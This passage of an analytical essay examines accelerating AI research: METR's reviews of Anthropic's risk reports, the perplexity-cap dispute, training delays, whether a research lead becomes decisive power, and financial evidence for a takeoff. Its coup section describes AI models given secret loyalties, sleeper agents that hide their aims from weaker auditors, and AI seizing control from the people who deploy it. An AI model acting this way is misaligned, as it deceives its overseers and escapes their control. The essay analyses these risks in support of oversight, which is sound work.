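Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that their answers would help decide whether to rule out the capability.

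METR's other main objection was that showing the model couldn't fully automate research, as Anthropic had tried to do, doesn't rule out the danger. An AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

METR said in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating research after months of public use. By then, Anthropic also had the more capable Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor METR's review covered.

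In the public version of its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

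METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, but it would have been equally true of a company with an acceleration of 1.2, and it omitted Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its own figure was above or below 2.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Mowshowitz cites figures from later system cards, the documents that accompany new models: a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model.

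On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report alongside its acceleration assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks before publication, was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

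In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so Anthropic has good reason not to play down a threshold it expects to cross. But filings routinely list anything that might go wrong, and "may" commits Anthropic to very little. The statement is better evidence that the company took the possibility seriously than that it had measured a doubling.

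### How much outside reviewers see

METR carried out all four of the outside checks below, but with very different access:

| Check | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's section on automated research | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, published in September | Company scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests of its own | Review and edit, with METR approving the final version |
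| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact; it removed most of the most informative evidence |

METR (2026) describes the second of these as a preliminary assessment. METR had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for its own tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future.

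The two reviews of Anthropic's reports relied largely on arguments the company had already written down, and Anthropic removed nothing from them. It removed a great deal once METR had seen data on how the company trains its models. A review published without redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness, because the reviewer may have seen little that the company would want to remove.

Other companies offer less to check. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

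### Measuring the pace inside a company

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of automation, the share of research and development that Claude leads. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

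A straight line through the two numbers reaches 100% in November 2027. Shares like this often follow an S-shaped curve instead, in which the odds grow by a constant factor. The odds here roughly doubled each month, and at that rate the share would pass 90% around January 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last few per cent are the hardest tasks and take years.

OpenAI counts how much work its agents do, how that work is split by type, and how often people have to step in. It has proposed perplexity as a separate measure of how much the models themselves are improving.

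### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each fragment of the text, the model assigns a probability, *p*, to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss, *L*, is the average surprise over *N* fragments, and perplexity is a simple function of it:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four equally likely options. If that probability rises to 50%, the perplexity falls to 2.

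On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits of this kind for the industry, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

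Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in OpenAI's data, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, with another large gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model. If the data are right, OpenAI's recent progress doesn't come only from reinforcement learning. Toby Ord worries that this pattern could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into fragments after GPT-4, which can shift the scores.

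AI models can become more capable during a long flat stretch in perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, these models' capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores in the whole group (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap doesn't cover.

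Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that it would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could easily game it. Kaplan also argued that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

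Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had already raised several of these points in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a cap, because egregious cheating would probably come to light and companies could add other limits later.

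Perplexity has serious gaps as a limit, including the omission of later training and others that Pachocki had listed, but it is more useful as a disclosure. Anyone who has both a company's loss curve and its index scores can estimate how much of a speed-up came from pretraining. METR's public assessment of Anthropic didn't allow such an estimate. Publishing also put pressure on a rival. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to release its own figures, and it did so four days later.

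### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said it would use the time to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

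The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that delaying the run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect could be this small because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the run can use its findings when it starts in January.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every generation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The wait sets a minimum time before a new AI model can improve its successor, but researchers carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

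The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause, so it has some reason to stress how little this one achieves. But it does think some measures would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. All these figures depend on models of a process that nobody has observed.

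Outsiders can't easily check either of Anthropic's commitments, since they can't see when a training run starts or which model a researcher is using. Evaluators working inside the company could check both. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the principles Amodei wants in legislation.

### The most useful disclosures, and the case for secrecy

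METR's account of what it received shows that Anthropic already tracks much of what outsiders would need, including training compute by type, scores for internal models and forecasts for future ones. Five disclosures would help most:

- How the company divides its compute each quarter between training runs, experiments, AI researchers and customers. This would test Tadepalli's explanation of the speed-up at Anthropic. Larsen and Dean propose that independent auditors verify such figures.
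- Index scores and pretraining losses for all major internal models, dated by when most employees could first use them.
- The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, measured the same way every year. Without it, nobody can estimate the returns to research effort well.
- How often people have to correct AI agents on research tasks of a given length, including tasks that last weeks.
- The exact earlier rate that the company uses to judge whether its progress has doubled.

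The companies' main objection is that such details would help rivals go faster, which is also the reason for Anthropic's redactions. This is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. The objection is strongest for methods. A figure for the overall pace reveals much less, though it is still of some use to a competitor. Every other company learned from OpenAI's loss curve that pretraining had started to produce worthwhile gains again after almost three years. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback and decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

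Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments and outside auditors, which would protect most commercial secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Either way, the public would still rely on someone else's judgement, as it now relies on METR's. Publishing the figures after a delay would avoid that, but at Anthropic's current pace, six-month-old figures would describe models about 15 index points behind the newest. The company used to take a year to make that much progress.

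## How a research lead could become decisive advantage

A company whose models are 15 index points ahead of everyone else's has a better product, but that alone doesn't give it power over others. To gain a decisive advantage, the company would have to build a large lead, keep it for long enough, and turn it into economic, military or political power. It could fail at any of these steps even if AI progress accelerates enormously.

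### How big the lead gets

Suppose two AI companies are three months apart. The leader reaches the point where AI can run the research loop and starts to progress at ten times the ordinary pace. By the time its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader's advantage has grown to 30 months of ordinary progress. For comparison, Anthropic's models took only 24 months to go from four-minute tasks to 12-hour ones.

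The gap is the leader's speed multiplied by the time its rival needs to start a loop of its own, and it shrinks if either is smaller:

| Assumption | Gap when the rival starts, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| The leader runs at 10 times the ordinary pace for three months | 30 |
| Returns diminish, so the leader runs at 10 times, then 5, then 2.5 | 17.5 |
| The leader runs at 10 times, but the rival's own tools triple its speed, so it starts after one month | 10 |
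| The leader runs at twice the ordinary pace for three months | 6 |
| Both companies already run at twice the ordinary pace | 3 |

In the last row, the gap doesn't grow. That row resembles late 2026 if other leading companies have sped up about as much as METR thinks Anthropic has.

A sudden jump to ten times the ordinary pace is also unlikely. In the illustrative calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress takes about a year and a half after full automation to reach that pace. If the pace follows the feedback equation until then, the leader makes 3.3 months of ordinary progress in the first three months. But by the time the leader reaches the tenfold pace, a rival three months behind on the same path trails by about 18 months of ordinary progress. A lead that looks harmless early in an explosion can therefore become large later. Ord expects this widening to make a winner-take-all outcome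 more likely.

In all these examples the rival stays on the leader's path and is never more than three months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo once overlooked the difference between these two ways of measuring a lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that one project could come to dominate even if takeoff lasted several years. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for dominance during the Industrial Revolution, so if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He added that leads of that length are fairly common.

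In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument, the assumption that a company with a three-year lead could keep it while progress sped up. If each company's acceleration comes from its own work, the follower reaches each stage three years after the leader, even as the gap in capability grows. But if most of the acceleration comes from sources that help both companies at once, such as published research, the follower catches up in time and the lead shrinks to less than three years.

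For example, suppose a company starts 12 months ahead, the whole field runs at ten times the ordinary pace for a year, and the company keeps a tenth of the new ideas to itself. Those private ideas add 12 months of ordinary progress to its lead, doubling it to 24 months. But a rival working at nine or ten times the ordinary pace could make that much progress in under three months.

A commenter on the review asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas or the lead in time, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure. Both seem to matter, because a lead in ideas lets the leader do things others can't for as long as its lead in time lasts. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough of a lead.

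### Keeping it

The simplest way to keep a lead is not to release the models. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the most powerful abilities, such as weapons research and advanced hacking, will probably stay private for safety reasons. The leading developer could also use a temporary advantage to buy more chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for rules that hold them back. Rising costs also protect the lead, because few organisations can afford frontier training. A government that merged all its country's projects into one could create a lead of many years.

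Whitfill and Wu quote a similar prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But one of the two estimates in their own research implies that extra researchers achieve little without extra experiments. If that is right, a larger AI workforce won't preserve a lead unless the leader also has a larger share of the world's chips to run those experiments.

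A company that keeps a model secret gives up revenue from selling it but makes it harder to imitate. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. That lag is measured from release, so if the closed model's developer had already used it internally for three months, the open model is seven months behind the frontier. Secrecy also prevents imitators from training on the model's answers, as they can once it is released.

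A rival could get around all this by stealing the leader's model weights, which are files that contain the results of the whole training run. But if the leader advances at ten times the ordinary pace, a spy agency would have to steal a new model about every five weeks to stay within a year of ordinary progress. A commenter on Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that ordinary leaking and spying happen at a human pace, so they matter less as the leader speeds up. The commenter also expects a leader deep into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack.

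This argument is weakest at the beginning. A thief who steals the first model that can run the self-improvement loop doesn't need to steal later ones, because the model can improve itself on the thief's own chips. The thief would then be limited mostly by how many chips they have. Security therefore matters most just before the loop starts, when the leader doesn't yet have superhuman AI to defend its computers.

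People who change jobs also carry ideas to rivals, though not model weights or chips. Fewer ideas will probably spread this way as AI takes over the research, because fewer people will know how the newest model works. Forethought thinks full automation could leave only senior leaders with access to that model.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines whether leads like this usually fade or grow. It models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Meanwhile, ideas spread to the trailing economy.

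Whether a lead grows depends on whether feedback widens it faster than diffusion narrows it. Suppose, as a simplification, that feedback widens the gap by 30% a year. If diffusion narrows it by 40%, the gap shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about seven years. If diffusion narrows it by only 20%, the gap doubles in about seven years. In Sytsma's simulations, across a wide range of assumptions, early leads faded in some cases and compounded into extreme dominance in others. An intelligence explosion was sufficient for dominance but not necessary, because reinvested profits could also lead to dominance, though more slowly.

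A blog post about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, acknowledges that followers have historically tended to catch up, as when Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and America lost its dominance in semiconductors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match American models in January 2025, many people thought AI would follow the same pattern. But the post argues that a country can match another's models without matching its economy. Sytsma's model is also limited by two important assumptions, that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it.

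### From software to factories

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how a country might gain a decisive advantage by growing until the rest of the world is too small to resist it, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The argument relies on faster-than-exponential growth. Under such growth, a country that is ahead also grows faster than the countries behind it, so its share of world output keeps rising.

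Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output, about the American share, starts doubling yearly while everyone else grows at 3%:

| Head start before the others also double yearly | The country's share of world output by then |
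|---|---|
| 3 months | 28% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 56% |
| 5 years | 90% |

A three-month head start could be worth 30 months in software research, but it barely changes the balance of the world economy. At this rate of growth, a country would need a head start of about two years in factories to outgrow everyone else. A shorter one could be enough if the country's growth kept accelerating, or if it used its software lead to delay its rivals.

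It also has to build the automated economy first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production, averaged across types, has been doubling about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision gearboxes limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the current rate. At the average growth rate, reaching that limit would take about 15 years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as gearbox suppliers respond to demand, but even 500,000 robots would be few in a country with 160 million workers.

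An "industrial explosion" may be able to start without robots. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases. First, people do physical work under the direction of AI. Then machines build copies of themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They discuss doubling times as short as a week, and the limits natural resources would set. They think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that using a factory to build another doesn't require a new idea each time. A reason for caution is that only the first phase uses workers and machines that exist now.

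A country could lead in AI research for years and still lose the industrial race. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states could have an advantage in industry even if they reach human-level AI later, perhaps because they can clear land and approve power stations faster.

Other countries would also have time to react. A rival that saw the new mines and power stations could respond with an embargo, a blockade or an attack. The commenter who played down spying thought even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, and "maybe" of months, but only if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Forethought's essay sets military intervention aside. Sytsma finds that followers get much better results by acting while the gap is small, and that an advantage based on an intelligence explosion is hard to reverse once established.

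Countries could lose a great deal without anyone gaining a decisive advantage. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers a world in which countries without frontier AI have so little economic and political leverage that they may never be able to compete again. Several AI powers could dominate such a world together.

### Taking over a state from inside

Seizing existing power is faster than building it. A company with a few thousand employees couldn't win a war against the United States, but Kokotajlo points out that small groups often gain control of much larger organisations. Paul Christiano doubted that a company could gain a decisive advantage, but agreed that a major country could. Anyone who took control of the leading country would inherit its advantage.

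Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and many of them may refuse. Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

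The second of these depends most directly on automated research. Today, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need a team of engineers to build it, and one of them might report the plan. If AI did the engineering, the executive could ask for the change without anyone else knowing. That model could build the same loyalty into its successors, including ones that armies later used, and the executive could then order them to act at any time.

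Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. Forethought describes such deception as currently basic and easy to discover. It is more concerned about a future in which auditors' AI is weaker than the AI they inspect. Detection methods will also improve, but nobody knows whether they will improve faster than deception does.

A secret loyalty could also outlast the lead that made it possible. A company that was a year ahead of every auditor for just a few months could train the loyalty into its models during that time. But auditors would have better tools by the time rivals caught up, and armies usually take years to adopt new systems, so auditors would have to miss the loyalty repeatedly for it to reach military use.

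Most of the military routes (a flawed chain of command, a secret loyalty and a mass hack) require the army to have already widely deployed armed robots or drones that can operate without people. The exception is a private force that a small group builds quickly in secret, but that requires factories. The automated force needed may still be smaller than this suggests, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. All of these routes are harder if a government buys its military AI from several independent developers, as Forethought recommends.

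A country's quickest route to a decisive advantage over another is probably through computer networks. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that rivals who expect this have a reason to threaten or attack first, so a country could provoke a war by appearing to be about to win. But a country that disabled an opponent's networks for a week still wouldn't control its territory, and a nuclear-armed opponent might retaliate by other means.

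### Who would be in control

The word "leader" can refer to very different holders of power:

| In control | What it starts with | What it lacks | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | The best models, and the staff who run them | Armed forces, territory, often its own chips | A government that seizes its data centres |
| A government | Armed forces, police, the power to make laws | Expertise, unless a company cooperates | Courts, elections, other states |
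| A few individuals | High office in a company or government | Everyone else's obedience, until AI replaces them | Colleagues who find out early enough |
| The AI itself | Many copies, and access to the systems it works on | Legal authority and a physical presence | Developers who notice and shut it down |

A company is the most likely to hold the research lead, but it is also the easiest to stop. It depends on electricity, courts and usually chips made by someone else. A government could take it over in a day if officials understood what the company had. The more realistic danger is that a few leaders of the company and the government would work together.

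Control could also pass from people to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make such a takeover easier. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and they have removed the soldiers and officials who might have kept it in check. Even if their coup succeeded, the AI could then pursue its own plans instead of theirs.

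### Reasons to expect no single winner

The standard objection is that several leaders will be close together. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, which argues against this view, describes it as AI developing like the Industrial Revolution, with many groups sharing the gains through trade and theft and the weaker ones forming coalitions against the strongest. The arithmetic above supports this view for modest speed-ups. If three companies stay within three months of one another and all run at twice the ordinary pace, the third is at most six months of ordinary progress behind the first. At ten times the ordinary pace, it is up to 30 months behind, and the second and third would have to combine their chips and research very quickly for a coalition to be of much use.

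*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that competitors and eventually open models will match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first restricted to selected organisations. This spread makes it harder for the leader to dominate everyone, but it also makes it easier for small groups to cause chaos. The post warns that when many groups have such a model, a damaging attack on important networks takes fewer people, and that such an attack might help a coup at the right moment.

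Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the gains will be so abrupt. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. Narayanan applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads. Many software companies now have AI write almost all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, which would leave a human bottleneck and help people stay in control. But he thinks a fully closed loop could upset that balance and would be a good target for regulation.

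AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* replies that people are adopting AI very quickly. It cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But such surveys count anyone who uses a chatbot, while Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how long organisations take to rebuild their work around a technology, so both claims could easily be right.

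Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt the industrial route and any coup that needs an automated army. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the hacking route, because one organisation can use a superhuman hacker without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Slow diffusion could even increase the leader's advantage. Lambert (2026) observes in *Where I stand on RSI* that only a few organisations, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, use thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. Those few would get further ahead if everyone else took ten years to learn how.

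The economics writer Noah Smith complains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have about AI safety.

There is a good case for this. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether it took six months or six years to develop. Sytsma's result also means that one country could gain lasting dominance without an explosion. But speed matters a great deal to the claim that a research lead could become decisive, because it turns a three-month gap into a 30-month one. Of the routes to concentrated power, an explosion also gives courts, legislatures and rivals the least time to respond.

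### Signs that power is concentrating

The earliest sign that a research lead is becoming decisive is probably a growing gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. This gap should be measured in both months and points on a capability index. If the company's scores start rising twice as fast, the same three-month release delay will leave the public model twice as many points behind. A longer delay may just mean more safety testing, but it would be more worrying if the company also stopped telling outside evaluators what the internal model could do.

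The gap between the first and third developers shows whether a coalition could still balance the leader. It is more informative than the gap between the first and second, because the top two companies could pull away together and then merge or come under the same government. If all three speed up but stay within a few months of each other in both released and internal models, a single winner becomes less likely. A gap that widens for a year after the leader automates its research would be much stronger evidence for a single winner than a release-day record score, which may only reflect who released a model most recently.

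The leader's share of the world's compute matters more than its total. A company that doubles its chips while its rivals double theirs has gained no advantage over them. It would be in a much stronger position if it controlled half the world's AI chips, especially if it owned them, because it could lose access to rented chips. In industry, the equivalent sign of a strong position would be robot factories and power stations, which satellites can photograph.

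The number of people who direct the systems is harder to observe. Useful figures would include how many employees can use a model without its safety restrictions, and how many must approve a change to which instructions it will obey. Forethought fears that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, and that a head of state could do the same on grounds of national security. Total headcount is a poor substitute, because a company with thousands of employees could still let two of them make such a change. An auditor could test the approval rule by asking a senior executive to attempt an unauthorised change and seeing who notices.

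## Why financial projections are weak evidence

Outsiders can follow an AI company's money far more easily than its research, so people often treat financial news as a sign of how close a takeoff is. This news mixes earned revenue, forecast revenue, investors' valuations of companies (and the spending they fund), and market prices such as interest rates.

How much a financial projection should change our minds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the projection if a takeoff is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if AI is merely becoming very useful. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a takeoff will begin within a few years. A prominent investor then projects that two AI companies will soon earn a trillion dollars a year. If such a projection has a 60% chance of appearing before a takeoff and a 40% chance otherwise,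 the ratio is 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of about 14%.

A direct measurement can change the estimate much more than a financial projection can. Suppose auditors found that several successive models had each taken less time to develop than the last, with equal gains and no extra chips. If the probability of this finding is 50% before a takeoff and 5% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises an estimate of 10% to about 53%.

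The percentages below are illustrative:

| Observation | Probability if a takeoff is coming | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI companies together earn over $100 billion a year in 2026 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| A prominent investor projects $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| No prominent investor projects anything like that | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 7% |
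| Investors value an AI company at over $1 trillion | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Long-term real interest rates jump by several percentage points | 20% | 4% | 5 | 36% |
| They don't jump | 80% | 96% | 0.83 | 8% |
| Successive models arrive faster without more chips | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |

Five trillion-dollar projections would raise 10% to 46% if they were independent, but analysts read each other and use the same company figures.

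### Revenue already earned

Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (凤凰网, 2026). *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (虎嗅网, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, cites the company's prospectus for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. The prospectus figures are about the most reliable financial data on AI because misstating them carries legal risk.

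Financial projections show that customers find AI very useful, but a company doesn't need a takeoff to earn the projected revenue. 虎嗅网 reports one estimate that programming tools bring in about $90 billion a year, or roughly 15% of what American employers pay software, IT and data science staff. A coding assistant could earn that without being able to choose a worthwhile research project.

Revenue might even fall as a takeoff begins, because a company's own research competes with its customers for chips. 新智元's *Anthropic将成全球最赚钱公司！25岁AI股神167页绝密信刷屏* (2026), another Chinese report, puts Anthropic's in-house use of Claude at $44 million a month in the first half of 2026 and $420 million a month in the third quarter. The later figure is about 30% of Anthropic's total compute for running Claude. If the in-house share rose to 60% and the total stayed the same, the compute left for customers would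 shrink by 43%. Higher prices could make up some of the lost revenue. But a company that also kept its best model to itself could easily appear to be struggling while its research was moving faster than ever.

Accounting choices also change the figures a lot. In September 2026, many news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that someone had raised the figure by counting sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Without that adjustment, it was about $50 billion. The company's sales were the same under both methods, and the difference equals about three months of growth for a company whose revenue quadruples every year.

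Estimates of annual revenue also depend on the period used. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives $67 billion, compared with the $81 billion it reported for October. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing one company's quarter with another's best month can suggest a lead that may not exist.

### What a trillion dollars would take

Adding Anthropic's $81 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion in autumn 2026, although the sum mixes two ways of counting partner sales. The combined total at the end of 2027 depends on how fast it grows:

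| Growth per year | When frontier companies last grew this fast | Combined annualized revenue at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 2024 | $510 billion |
| 4.7 times | 2025 | $800 billion |
| 5.7 times | Between the 2025 and early 2026 rates | $1 trillion |
| 8 times | Early 2026 | $1.5 trillion |

An analyst could therefore make a trillion-dollar projection by extending past growth, without assuming recursive self-improvement. The projection could easily be too high, because growth usually slows as companies get larger.

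AI companies could also reach a trillion dollars in revenue without AI replacing most office workers. The world's employers pay white-collar staff about $30 trillion a year, according to 凤凰网, so AI companies would need to collect an amount equal to 3.3% of that. Reaching a trillion dollars in 2027 would be better evidence of a takeoff than projecting it, since few products spread that fast. But AI that is excellent at office work and bad at choosing experiments could still bring in that much.

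Companies' own projections are no better, because they have to impress investors without seeming absurd. In 2025 Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, and some sceptics took this modest figure as a sign that the company didn't expect AGI (AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do) by then. By October 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than twice that figure. Even if its leaders had expected an intelligence explosion, a bank would probably not have lent against projections that assumed one.

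### How earlier forecasts did

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. At that time, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

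Revenue was therefore about 70% higher than in *AI 2027*, while its authors judged in July that events overall were about 25% behind the scenario. The scenario's valuations were closer to what happened. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a spring 2025 essay, noted that the scenario valued its leading company at $1 trillion about a year later, on revenue of only $26 billion. Anthropic reached that value a few months late, with three times the revenue. The scenario looked too cautious when judged by its finances, but too aggressive when judged by how much AI was speeding up research.

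Todd's own forecasts showed a similar mismatch, with AI capabilities far too low and revenue probably too high. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of all frontier companies was $225 billion.

Superforecasters, by contrast, underestimated both revenue and AI ability. This suggests that the two are related, as one would expect, and that people who underestimate one tend to underestimate the other. But it is weak evidence about whether AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration.

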